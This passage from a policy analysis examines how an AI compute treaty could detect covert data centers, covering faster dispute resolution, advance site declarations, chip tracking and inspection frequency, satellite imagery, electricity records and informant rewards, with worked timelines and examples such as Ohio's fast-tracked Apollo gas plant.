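Governments could probably gain time most quickly by deciding faster. Each day they save on confirming and responding gives analysts another day to find the site. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have an executive council handle disputes on a timeline "measured in hours and days", in the hope that parties would wait for its ruling before acting on their own. Except in emergencies, parties would try measures such as sanctions before cyberattacks or military force. It is unknown whether governments would decide that fast, but moving from the slow case to the fast one would gain 113 days, almost as long as xAI's build took.

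#### Declaring sites in advance

A treaty could require states to declare each large data center before work begins. With a notice period of 180 days, a builder who complied and took 122 days would give 302 days of warning before the data center was finished. A builder could still declare nothing, but any large undeclared site would itself be a breach, so confirmation would take less time. This would help most with buildings prepared in advance.

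Some American states are moving in the opposite direction. Ohio passed a law that lets certain power plants win approval in as little as 45 days without a public hearing. The state approved the Apollo gas plant, which will serve Meta's data center in Bowling Green, on February 3, 2026, less than three months after the developer applied. It published the draft air permit only in March, after construction had started. A resident across the street told Reuters that nobody had informed her about the plant. The paperwork named a Meta subsidiary, Liames LLC, as the customer, and the code name "Project Accordion" obscured details of the data center for almost two years, according to The Standard. Ohio legislators have since exempted large projects from public records laws and made it possible to prosecute officials who release the information.

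A declaration also has to be accurate. By July 2026, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at xAI's Southaven power plant, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. If a company could understate the equipment at a publicly known site by more than half, a treaty would need inspectors to check declared sites as well as look for undeclared ones.

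#### Tracking the chips

Tracking chips would help more than watching construction if a site had been prepared in advance, because moving the chips could trigger an alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking is feasible because so few companies can make the necessary parts and equipment. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production of new chips.

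Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of the chips afterward. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there, which would require no new technology. The chips could also report their location by responding to servers around the world. States would then need fewer inspections, but the chips would have to resist tampering, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

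How often inspectors count the chips would matter a great deal. Suppose a state removes 100,000 declared chips just after a count and takes 45 days to install them at a prepared site. If counts are more than 45 days apart, the chips will be installed before the next one.

| Inspectors notice the missing chips | Warning time (days) | Left in the fast case (days) |
|---|---|---|
| The same day, from cameras | 45 | 29 |
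| At a weekly count | 38 | 22 |
| At a monthly count | 15 | −1 |

A monthly count would be one day too slow, even with the faster response. These figures are also optimistic, because inspectors who find a chip missing won't know from the count where it went. Governments would have to find the site as well as confirm the theft, so confirmation would probably take longer than at a known address. None of this covers chips sold before the treaty began that inspectors failed to trace.

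#### Watching existing buildings

Searches for cleared land miss conversions of existing buildings, such as Colossus 1, so inspectors would also need regular images of large industrial buildings. With quarterly images, new equipment could go unphotographed for up to 91 days, leaving analysts as few as 15 of the 106 days available in a 122-day build to work out what it was. Monthly images would leave them 76. If a country had 10,000 such buildings and each sharp image cost $1,000, the monthly program would cost $120 million a year before any discount. A major government could afford that, but the images would still miss the weeks of indoor work before any equipment appeared outside.

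Electricity records could narrow the list, because a data center's demand is high and nearly constant day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that other continuous users, such as cryptocurrency mines, look similar, and that the method needs the utility's help. It would also be less useful where data centers generate their own power, since their plants may never appear in a utility's customer records. Cleanview counted at least 57 off-grid plants for individual data centers proposed or under construction in the United States, with a total capacity of 73,000 megawatts, according to The Standard. However, rows of turbines are easier to see from above than a grid connection.

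#### Rewarding informants

An informant could reveal a site before it had any visible equipment. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Builders need hundreds or thousands of workers, so even if each one is unlikely to talk, the chance that at least one does is much higher.

If a site has 1,000 workers and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it in any month, the chance that at least one does so is 63% in the first month and 95% within three months. The chance falls to 31% in the first month and 68% within three if factory-made modules cut the workforce on site to 375, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate of the hours saved. Faster construction would reduce both the time in which someone could report the site and the number of people there who might, although the factory workers would know something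 too.

Real workers wouldn't decide independently whether to report. A state that wanted secrecy could choose workers it trusted, punish anyone who spoke, and tell most of them nothing about the building's purpose. A worker who had never seen the chips might not know there was anything to report. Rewards for reporting would have to come with protection for informants and their families.
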